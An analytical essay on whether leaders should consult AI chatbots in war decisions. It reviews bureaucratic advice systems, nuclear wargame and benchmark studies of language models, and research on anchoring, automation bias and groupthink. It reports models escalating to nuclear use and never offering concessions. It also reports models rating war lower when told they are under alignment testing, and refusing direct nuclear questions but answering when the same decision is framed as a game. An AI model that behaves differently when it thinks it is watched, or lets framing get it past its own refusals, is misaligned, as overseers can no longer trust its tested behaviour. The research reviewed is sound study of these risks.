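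Saunders argues that this bargaining gives American decisions a "hawkish bias". Democratic presidents, for example, often fear looking weak, so they appoint hawks and then have to listen to them. A chatbot has no budget to protect and cannot threaten to resign. It can also answer questions that a president may not want to ask officials. If the president asks the Joint Chiefs what would follow from a withdrawal, they learn that the president is considering one, and the news may reach the press.

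The case for a private AI adviser is strongest where a leader hears from one powerful department and cannot check what it says. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved the army's incursion at Kargil in Indian-held Kashmir, believing that other countries would not object strongly. Pakistani diplomats knew they would, but Sharif had no institution to compare their judgement with the army's. If he had asked a private model how Washington would react, it might well have given him the diplomats' answer. Unofficial channels have helped other leaders. Deng Xiaoping got most of his good information about the poor state of China's army through them, because people were afraid to speak candidly in formal meetings. But he got it shortly before he invaded Vietnam in 1979, when he had already committed himself to the war.

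The example of Deng comes from *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, a ChinaTalk interview with Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University. Yet Jost's research as a whole counts against replacing departments with a private source. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), he asks why some states start crises and fail to get what they wanted. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025) explains that the answer depends on how information travels. In "integrated" systems, departments advise the leader together and can check one another's claims. In "siloed" systems like Sharif's, each department reports to the leader separately, and in "fragmented" systems the leader shuts them out. Using data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015, Jost found that states with integrated systems achieved their goals in crises more often than other states.

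Two decisions by Mao Zedong illustrate the difference. In 1962 he feared that Chiang Kai-shek would invade from Taiwan with American help. His foreign ministry suspected that Chiang was acting alone. When a Chinese diplomat in Warsaw asked the Americans, they said they would not support an attack, and Mao held back. By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the ministry's links to him, and he ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border to deter Moscow. The Soviet Union escalated instead, although Jost found no sign in Soviet records that it had been planning to attack.

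An AI model can search what governments and newspapers have written down, but in a crisis those records often don't include the adversary's intentions, and leaders need embassies and spies to find them out. A chatbot would have been little use to Mao in 1962, because the fact he needed was not in any document until a diplomat asked for it.

Shutting officials out also changes how they behave. Jost argues that they stop trying to establish what is true and instead try to find out what the leader believes, or write reports so bland that no outcome can embarrass them. If officials learned that a president trusted a chatbot more than their memos, some would presumably do the same. The chatbot's advice would also get worse if its context included their reports.

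Lyndon Johnson believed that NSC meetings leaked "like a sieve", so he moved the important discussions of Vietnam to a small Tuesday lunch. The lunch did not leak, but it also left out most of the people who had doubts about escalation. Consulting an AI in private would narrow the group further, since not even the defence secretary would hear the answer.

Mastro questions how far this evidence applies. Officials may lack the crucial information themselves, and leaders often misread accurate intelligence because it conflicts with what they already believe. An integrated system solves neither problem. Jost's data also end before leaders had chatbots, and they compare systems that include officials with systems that exclude them, so they provide little evidence about a leader who keeps the committees and adds a private model. If Sharif had taken a chatbot's warning to his diplomats and generals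 and asked them to debate it, he would have been repairing his advisory system. But the leaders most drawn to a private adviser may be those who distrust their officials, and they are the least likely to bring its warnings to them for debate.

A leader who got perfect advice in private would still need the departments' support. *Shaping National Security Decisions* (Karlin, 2026) retells Saunders's account of Barack Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. Obama gave up the approach he preferred and chose a course between the military's plan and Vice President Joe Biden's smaller one, because he wanted the whole national security team to support it. A chatbot that agreed with him would not have removed his need for that support. Nor could a chatbot have replaced Colin Powell's endorsement of the invasion of Iraq in January 2003, which gave George W. Bush the backing of someone whose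 reputation few others in the cabinet could match.

Departments that resist a president are sometimes right, too. After a bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut in October 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger apparently failed to carry out Ronald Reagan's orders to widen the rules for using force in response. Karlin rightly finds that worrying for civilian control. But she also credits the Pentagon's scepticism about the mission with helping the United States to cut its losses when Reagan withdrew the Marines in early 1984. A chatbot could have made the same argument against staying, but Reagan could have ignored it far more easily than he could ignore Weinberger.

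## What AI models recommend in simulated crises

Governments don't publish the advice their AI models give, so the evidence on what they recommend in a crisis comes from simulations, in which researchers describe a scenario to a model and record what it chooses. In most of these experiments the model plays a national leader, but in a few it advises one, which is closer to how a president would use it.

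### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues published the best-known early study in January 2024. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, each ran a world of eight invented countries for fourteen simulated days. The countries could sign trade deals, send messages, launch cyber attacks, invade one another or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated early on by a statistically significant amount. Peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones, but most models had rare outbursts of violence, some of them nuclear. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that older wargames also led to more nuclear use when computers ran more of the game.

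Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 107 national security experts into 21 teams and gave them a simulated standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams recommended rules of engagement to the president, then planned a response after a new AI-enabled weapon had killed some of the militia. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game in sets of 80 runs, usually by writing out a discussion among six imaginary officials.

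GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on 8. The models were more willing to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. Later papers tend to cite the study as evidence that models are more aggressive than experts, but its results were mixed. Two smaller findings are more worrying for anyone who wants advice from a model. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often. The simulated officials also agreed with one another, in what the researchers call "farcical harmony", and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

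In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University adapted a Stanford game about the same strait, and GPT-4 behaved more cautiously than the human players. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a human version of the NSC's Deputies Committee and a version played by GPT-4 separately faced the same crisis. The human committee threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 preferred high-level talks and defensive measures. GPT-4 also proposed evacuation plans and a public communications campaign, which the humans had not considered but said they would probably have adopted.

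The team playing China backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwanese-held island groups, to prepare for an invasion. This is weak evidence that cautious advice invites attack, because it comes from a single game, the players on the China team were Americans, and the organisers had not fully separated them from the human committee's discussions. GPT-4 also ignored some questions. The game is better evidence that a model can add options to a list than that GPT-4's overall strategy was worse than the humans'.

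### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in much longer games. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program listed these actions in words, without numbers. Occasionally it replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and notified only the side whose action had changed.

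At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two occurred when the accident rule escalated already extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Nuclear moves seldom worked as threats, since the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

The 95 per cent figure is a share of games, which looks more alarming than a share of moves would. An average game lasted about 16 turns, or 32 moves. If every move had an independent one-in-ten chance of being a nuclear strike, about 97 per cent of such games would include at least one, since 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97. Real moves depend on earlier ones, so this is not an estimate of Payne's rate per move, but it shows that nearly every game can include a strike even if most moves are not strikes.

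Eight of the 30 available actions gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was returning to the starting position, which they did in about 7 per cent of moves. A losing model sometimes reduced its violence but never offered the other side anything. Of the results, this lack of concessions bears most directly on advice. Leaders have ended real crises with concessions, as Kennedy did in 1962, so an adviser that never suggested one would leave out an important option.

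Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for models to learn than capitulation, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to a leader's reputation. The game's design could also have discouraged concessions. Every game ended with a winner, so giving ground mostly brought a player closer to defeat. In real diplomacy, both sides can prefer a compromise to fighting on.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of cases and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne suspects that post-training had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have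 contributed. If the deadline effect is real, officials who tested a model only on slow-moving crises would learn little about what it would recommend to a president facing a deadline.

### Changing the instructions

Other researchers have found much more restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let each set its own goals. The countries avoided war, even when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

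League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's aims more than from the models. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text full of coercion and deterrence theory. Panda and Reddie also argue in War on the Rocks that wargames are valuable because they yield data about humans, who play with professional habits and tacit beliefs. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let players write their own moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. But an earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), makes their explanation more plausible. Models facing geopolitical scenarios in English could negotiate, match the adversary or escalate, and they chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. They took more risks when the prompt described the situation in terms of losses,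 but usually did so by matching the adversary.

The language of the question can affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were strategic advisers to a country competing for an invented resource. The country had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, so a strike would guarantee victory without retaliation. Touchent wrote three versions, in which the country was losing, level or already winning, and ran each 30 times per model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

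Five models recommended a launch in most runs in every language, even when their side was already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so less often. In the winning version, it recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then varied the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the prompt. With the English prompt, adding a seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral consequences and civilian lives, which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

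### Recommendations from a fixed list

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tests models by asking them for recommendations rather than having them play a game. The company Scale AI developed it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and announced it on 3 December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

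In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

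The country a model advised affected its answers more than the sentences added to the prompt. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this may reflect real doctrine, since a quarter of the answers in one sample of prompts about China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not significantly lower it for any model. Across five runs of each escalation prompt, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts. Restraint in one area did not carry over to another. For example, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than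 five of the other seven.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power with limited time | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a side that expects to win and faces no retaliation | Every run |
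| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | Recommend one of five responses for a real country | Under 2% of answers |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when it answers a single question. But Touchent's test was also a single question, and the same model recommended a launch every time.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) does. It compares six models with American graduate students in four simulations, which covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The models were given the same briefings and lists of options as the students. They picked the students' option in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 per cent of second-round ones. The researchers interpret this as the models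 drifting away from human judgement as a crisis develops, but part of the drop may be because the wildfire exercise, which produced the most agreement, had only one round. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models' justifications still used the language of stability and cooperation, so a leader who judged a memo by its tone could miss that its proposals had become harsher.

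### De Waal's memo on Iran

Alex de Waal, a researcher on conflict and famine at Tufts University, tried something closer to a real request. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking Claude for a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president on the possible outcomes of joining Israel in an attack on Iran that began by killing the Supreme Leader. Claude was to use only public material dated on or before 26 February 2026.

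Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes. The memo predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz, activate allied armed groups and strike American and Gulf facilities. It gave a rapid political collapse in Iran a 10 to 15 per cent chance, a prolonged regional war 40 to 50 per cent, and a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners 35 to 45 per cent. It treated a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards, which it called the Venezuela model, as nearly impossible. It also warned that Israel and the United States would disagree about targets and how the war should end, and advised the president to weigh alternatives such as sabotage and sanctions.

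A commercial model can quickly produce a memo that raises the possibility of the strait closing, which officials later said a broader council could have examined harder. It is much less clear that Claude would have written the same memo before the war. De Waal checked that every source was dated 26 February or earlier, but this does not rule out hindsight. If Anthropic had trained that version of Claude on anything written after the attack, an instruction to use older material could not remove it from the weights. A web page can also keep its original date after an editor updates it, and a search engine may rank an old warning highly because later events made it famous.

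Hindsight may also have shaped the question. De Waal knew how the war had begun when he asked about an attack with Israel that started with an assassination, and he asked explicitly how Iran would retaliate. An official in February might have asked only whether a limited strike would stop Iran's nuclear programme. Asking for "scenarios, risks" also invites warnings. If he had asked for the best case for joining, he might have received an equally fluent memo in favour.

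De Waal reports one memo and presents it as an informal test. A fairer trial would use a model whose training ended before the war and an archive that stops at the same date. People who did not know the outcome would write the questions, and they would include wars that never happened, to see whether the model predicts disaster every time.

### From playing a leader to advising one

A model that uses nuclear weapons when playing a president in Payne's games may not urge a real president to use them. Its behavior would have to stay the same when it is an adviser, with different stakes and a different prompt, and often after an update. It would also have to stay the same whether or not the prompt looks like a test.

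Inferring how a model would advise a president from how it plays one is a serious problem, because models can behave differently in the two roles. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. Each model first had to pick a side. When then told which side to argue, all six argued either one at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own choice. The models diverged when a user who leaned one way asked for help with public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 tended to push its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually gave no verdict. Playing a president resembles arguing an assigned side, because the prompt supplies the aim, so it may reveal little about the advice the same model would give. However, these questions did not concern war, and none of the crisis experiments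 gave one model the same crisis in both roles.

Calling the model an adviser doesn't make it restrained either. Touchent called the models advisers but also told them in the prompt that their leaders expected them to win. A president's staff could give a real AI adviser much the same instruction without thinking of it as a game.

Higher stakes may change a model's recommendations less than one would expect. A model loses nothing in a nuclear war, simulated or real, so the stakes can affect its output only through the words in its context. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models lack it. A model's choice takes effect at once when it plays the leader, but when it advises one, a person who can be afraid still has to give the order. Payne's results therefore overstate the danger to the extent that this person resists the advice.

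The prompts in simulations are also much narrower than a government's would be. Payne's prompts gave the leaders personalities and told some of them that "this opportunity may not come again", a phrase Claude repeated when it explained a strategic nuclear threat. A real briefing would add allies, legal limits, intelligence and public opinion. Fixed lists of options also distort recommendations. When the benchmark's developers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames with language models should be used to expose failures and should not inform policy without an auditable case for their safety. That seems right for Payne's games, which show that a failure is possible but not how often an adviser would produce it.

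Results also go out of date quickly and may not apply to similar models. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) ran an informal test in which a leader could save 1,000 civilians only by ordering a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern. A government would therefore have to test the exact version it uses and retest it after each update.

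A model may answer differently if the prompt looks like a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost, and collected 12,800 ratings. The average was 21, so playing a leader did not by itself produce high ratings. Adding a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values cut the average to 7, and ratings fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models afterward, mainly because success and public support mattered less.

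Chupilkin's sentence was explicit, so his experiment does not show how often models suspect a test on their own or what they do then. A wargame could also have the opposite effect. Several of Touchent's models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons but chose a move when the same decision was part of an academic game. A model could therefore look more cautious in a simulation than it would be in a real crisis if the prompt resembles a safety test, or more reckless if the prompt resembles a board game.

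## Anchoring and over-reliance on a machine's recommendation

An AI adviser's recommendation matters only as far as it influences the person who reads it. Suppose a president estimates a 30 per cent chance that an adversary will retaliate for a strike, then raises it to 50 per cent after seeing a model's estimate of 70 per cent. Whether that change is sensible or a mistake depends on what caused it.

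One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of later judgements to stay close to a first number or proposal. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People watched the wheel stop and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. They had no reason to trust the wheel, so a model's number might also influence a president who has little confidence in the model.

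Automation bias means trusting a machine's output over one's own evidence, or doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, after errors in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems and a habit of leaving it on automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

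If the model has a better record than the president on such questions, moving towards its estimate is justified trust. The shift from 30 to 50 looks the same whatever its cause. A researcher can separate the causes by varying the quality of the adviser, because someone whose trust is justified should move further towards the estimate of a well-tested model than towards that of an untested one.

### Weight of advice

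Psychologists measure the size of the shift with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The president's weight on the advice is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

The right weight for a president to give a model's advice depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are independent and neither leans consistently in one direction, the best weight is the variance of the president's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If they are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5. If the model's typical error is twice the president's, its variance is four times as large and the weight falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. In experiments, people usually move about 30 per cent of the way towards another person's advice, which is too little when that person is as good a judge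 as they are.

Even a modest weight can reverse a decision. If the president would order the strike only if the chance of retaliation were below 40 per cent, a weight of 0.25 would be enough to stop it, since 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 40.

The measure fails if nobody recorded the first estimate. A president who reads the model's estimate of 70 before forming a view and then says 50 might have said 10, 30 or 50 without it, which would make the weight 0.67, 0.5 or 0 respectively. Asking the president afterwards may not help, because having seen the 70 can bias that answer too. In the story of Trump and Grok, nobody has reported how Trump expected Venezuelans to react before he asked, so nobody can calculate how much the answer changed his view.

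The ratio is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a president who starts at 68, is advised 70 and settles on 66 has a weight of −1, although the estimate changed by only two points.

### Why people both prefer and distrust algorithms

In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. People also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when predicting song rankings and romantic attraction.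 When Logg and her co-authors asked 119 researchers to predict the result on attraction, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

The researchers probably had in mind work such as *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The paper reports five studies with 2,367 participants, in which the task was to forecast either how well business students would do or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster, usually themselves. The humans' errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the first task and 90 to 97 per cent larger in the second. Yet in the four studies that tested the effect of seeing the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, people who had seen them were less likely to bet on the model. In the first study, confidence in the model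 averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing the humans' larger mistakes reduced confidence in humans much less.

The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Leaders often haven't either, because a forecast about war may take years to prove right or wrong. A leader is more likely to catch a model making a small factual error in a speech, and could then distrust its advice on retaliation, even though the error is weak evidence about that advice. Another leader might trust that advice because the model writes good speeches.

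These studies used bare numbers from simple algorithms, whereas a chatbot can give reasons for its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding, while another group got no advice. The chatbots offered more facts and reasons than the human advisers, and participants rated them as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ between the groups. A leader's praise for a chatbot, such as Trump's reported view that Grok was "ingenious", is therefore weak evidence that its advice changed a decision. However, donations depend heavily on the donor's values, and advice may have more effect on a factual question, such as whether an adversary will retaliate.

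*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated how much weight people gave a recommendation when revising a forecast. The weight was 0.65 for a company's AI system, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert. The margins of error for the two AI systems overlapped widely, so their ranking is uncertain. When participants heard from both AI systems, they gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35. A president who reads the Pentagon's AI-written estimate and then asks a private chatbot could similarly take about two-thirds of the final number from machines.

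### Tests with security tasks and security professionals

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its recommendation was right.

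People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their predicted rate of switching peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

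Many participants had good reason to listen to an adviser, so not all of this switching was bias. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options. The curve is therefore clearer evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bias when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the other group. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for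 a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or machine, as people with justified trust should.

The study credits military education and training in AI, but it can't separate their effects from other differences between the groups. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The finding on aversion is less secure. The researchers counted participants as refusing correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. But their 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

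Cadets are also decades away from advising a president. Logg and colleagues tested 70 national security professionals who were nearer to that role, most of them US government employees or contractors. They answered the same questions as 301 members of the public, including the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to any advice. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice carried that label. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them, about sanctions for a cyber attack, it would have been better to ignore the advice, which gave a 12 per cent chance to something that then happened.

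Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for AI with the highest precision and 0.59 for AI with moderate precision. They also trusted AI more if a human kept some control and if international rules governed it. The officers read about an Army technology in a large war and rated it, though Lushenko presents their ratings as trust in AI for strategic deliberation. They received no advice, and as the donation experiment showed, people can rate an adviser highly without following it.

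None of these experiments measured how much a language model's advice on whether to use force changed the judgment of a serving head of government, minister or senior official.

### "A human approves, so human judgement governs"

This argument is a common defence of AI advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call it a "flawed presumption" that has spared military advice systems much of the scrutiny that autonomous weapons receive. The argument holds only if the person who approves a recommendation has a view of their own, can recognise a bad recommendation and is free to refuse it.

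Most people in the experiments still gave their own first estimates a third or more of the weight. Time pressure can reduce that share. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7 per cent of the time its wrong advice overturned a correct first assessment. They gave its estimate nearly as much weight as their own. A time limit increased the AI's influence and made the resulting errors larger, though not more frequent. Other studies have found that people rely on automation less when hurried, so the effect of time pressure probably depends on the task.

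The pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, but a president may have decades of experience in politics and none with the country in question. If the model's memo is the first thing the president reads about that country, the president has no earlier view to weigh against its estimate.

Recognising a bad recommendation is harder. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, but a president has no such guide to whether Iran will retaliate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that people struggle to verify these systems' recommendations independently when time is short. Expertise helps only if it lets someone tell good advice from bad, and Logg's professionals discounted both kinds. The cadets also used the adviser's testing record as a clue, but a model advising on war has hardly any such record.

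A president can legally reject a model's recommendation, but doing so may be politically risky. If a model warns of an attack, the president does nothing and the attack happens, the warning will be in the log. The experiments provide little evidence about this pressure. The cadets, for instance, earned a small course bonus for finishing the survey and faced no inquiry if they were wrong.

The argument is therefore right that a president who approves a strike must answer for it, but it is much weaker as a description of how the president reached the decision. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly places the main risk in how people use these systems and sometimes rely on them too much. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that people simply obey machines. A typical participant moved part of the way toward the machine's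 recommendation, which can be enough to change a close decision.

### Writing down a view first

One remedy is for leaders to record their own estimate, with a reason or two, before they see the model's. This supplies the initial estimate missing from the formula. Over many exercises, staff could also check whether a leader moves further toward the model's estimate when it is right than when it is wrong, which would suggest the leader's trust is justified.

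It is less certain that recording a view first improves the decision. The aircraft, weight-guessing and pathology experiments all had people answer before they saw any advice, so they cannot show what difference the order makes. The advice still influenced participants, so answering first does not remove its effect. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Committing to a view may therefore replace some automation bias with stubbornness. That would be a poor trade for a leader who already ignores advice, but less so for one who approves every recommendation.

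Writing down an estimate such as "30 per cent, because they backed down last year" takes a minute, which a president can spare in most crises but perhaps not during a missile alert that allows ten minutes for everything. Secrecy is a larger obstacle. A leader who fears that a written estimate could leak, or that an inquiry could later publish it, may write something safe instead of something honest. If the leader reads the number aloud, it can also anchor everyone else in the room, so each adviser should write one down before anybody speaks.

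The president's estimate should also stay out of the model's context, because language models tend toward sycophancy, giving answers that please the person asking. A model given the president's estimate of 30 per cent may return a figure close to it.

If the briefing already contains a model's estimate, it is too late for the president to record an independent view in the Oval Office. The president's figure of, say, 30 per cent may simply repeat an estimate that an analyst accepted from the model two days earlier. Where most advice arrives through staff, the analyst who first puts the question to the model most needs to write down an answer beforehand, and that answer should go to the president with the briefing.

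## Groupthink, with and without an AI in the room

Anchoring and automation bias can mislead a single reader, but leaders usually discuss a war with other people before they start one. That discussion can go wrong even when everyone is able and well informed. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He thought they come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes and suppress their doubts without deciding to, rather than staying silent out of fear.

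Janis considered cohesion, the members' attachment to the group and to one another, the most important cause of groupthink. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, lists the other conditions: the group is cut off from outside views, its leader promotes a favoured option, and it has no methodical way of comparing options. Janis later added a shared ideology, stress from an outside threat and low self-esteem.

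He described eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted, and think the enemy too evil, weak or stupid to need careful study. They put pressure on anyone who objects and censor themselves. The group then looks unanimous, because everyone takes silence for consent. Some members act as "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest of the group. Such a group often considers only two options and makes no plan for failure.

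### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, armed and trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy and his advisers had wrongly believed that the United States could hide its role, that obsolete bombers would destroy Castro's air force before the landing, that the exiles could hold a beachhead, and that Castro could not put down the uprisings that might follow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had given the plan a "fair chance", a phrase that concealed serious doubts.

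At least five people objected to the Bay of Pigs plan. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, sent Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk a memo against it but said little in the meetings, which he later blamed on "the circumstances of the discussion". Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had also taken Schlesinger aside at a party and told him that the president had made up his mind and everyone should now help. At the most important meeting, the president went round the table for a vote but did not call on Schlesinger.

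At Kennedy's invitation, Senator J. William Fulbright told the whole group that he opposed the plan. Kennedy then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. The other three objectors were Chester Bowles and Roger Hilsman at the State Department and Edward R. Murrow, who ran the government's overseas information agency. Rusk knew of their objections and did not pass them on.

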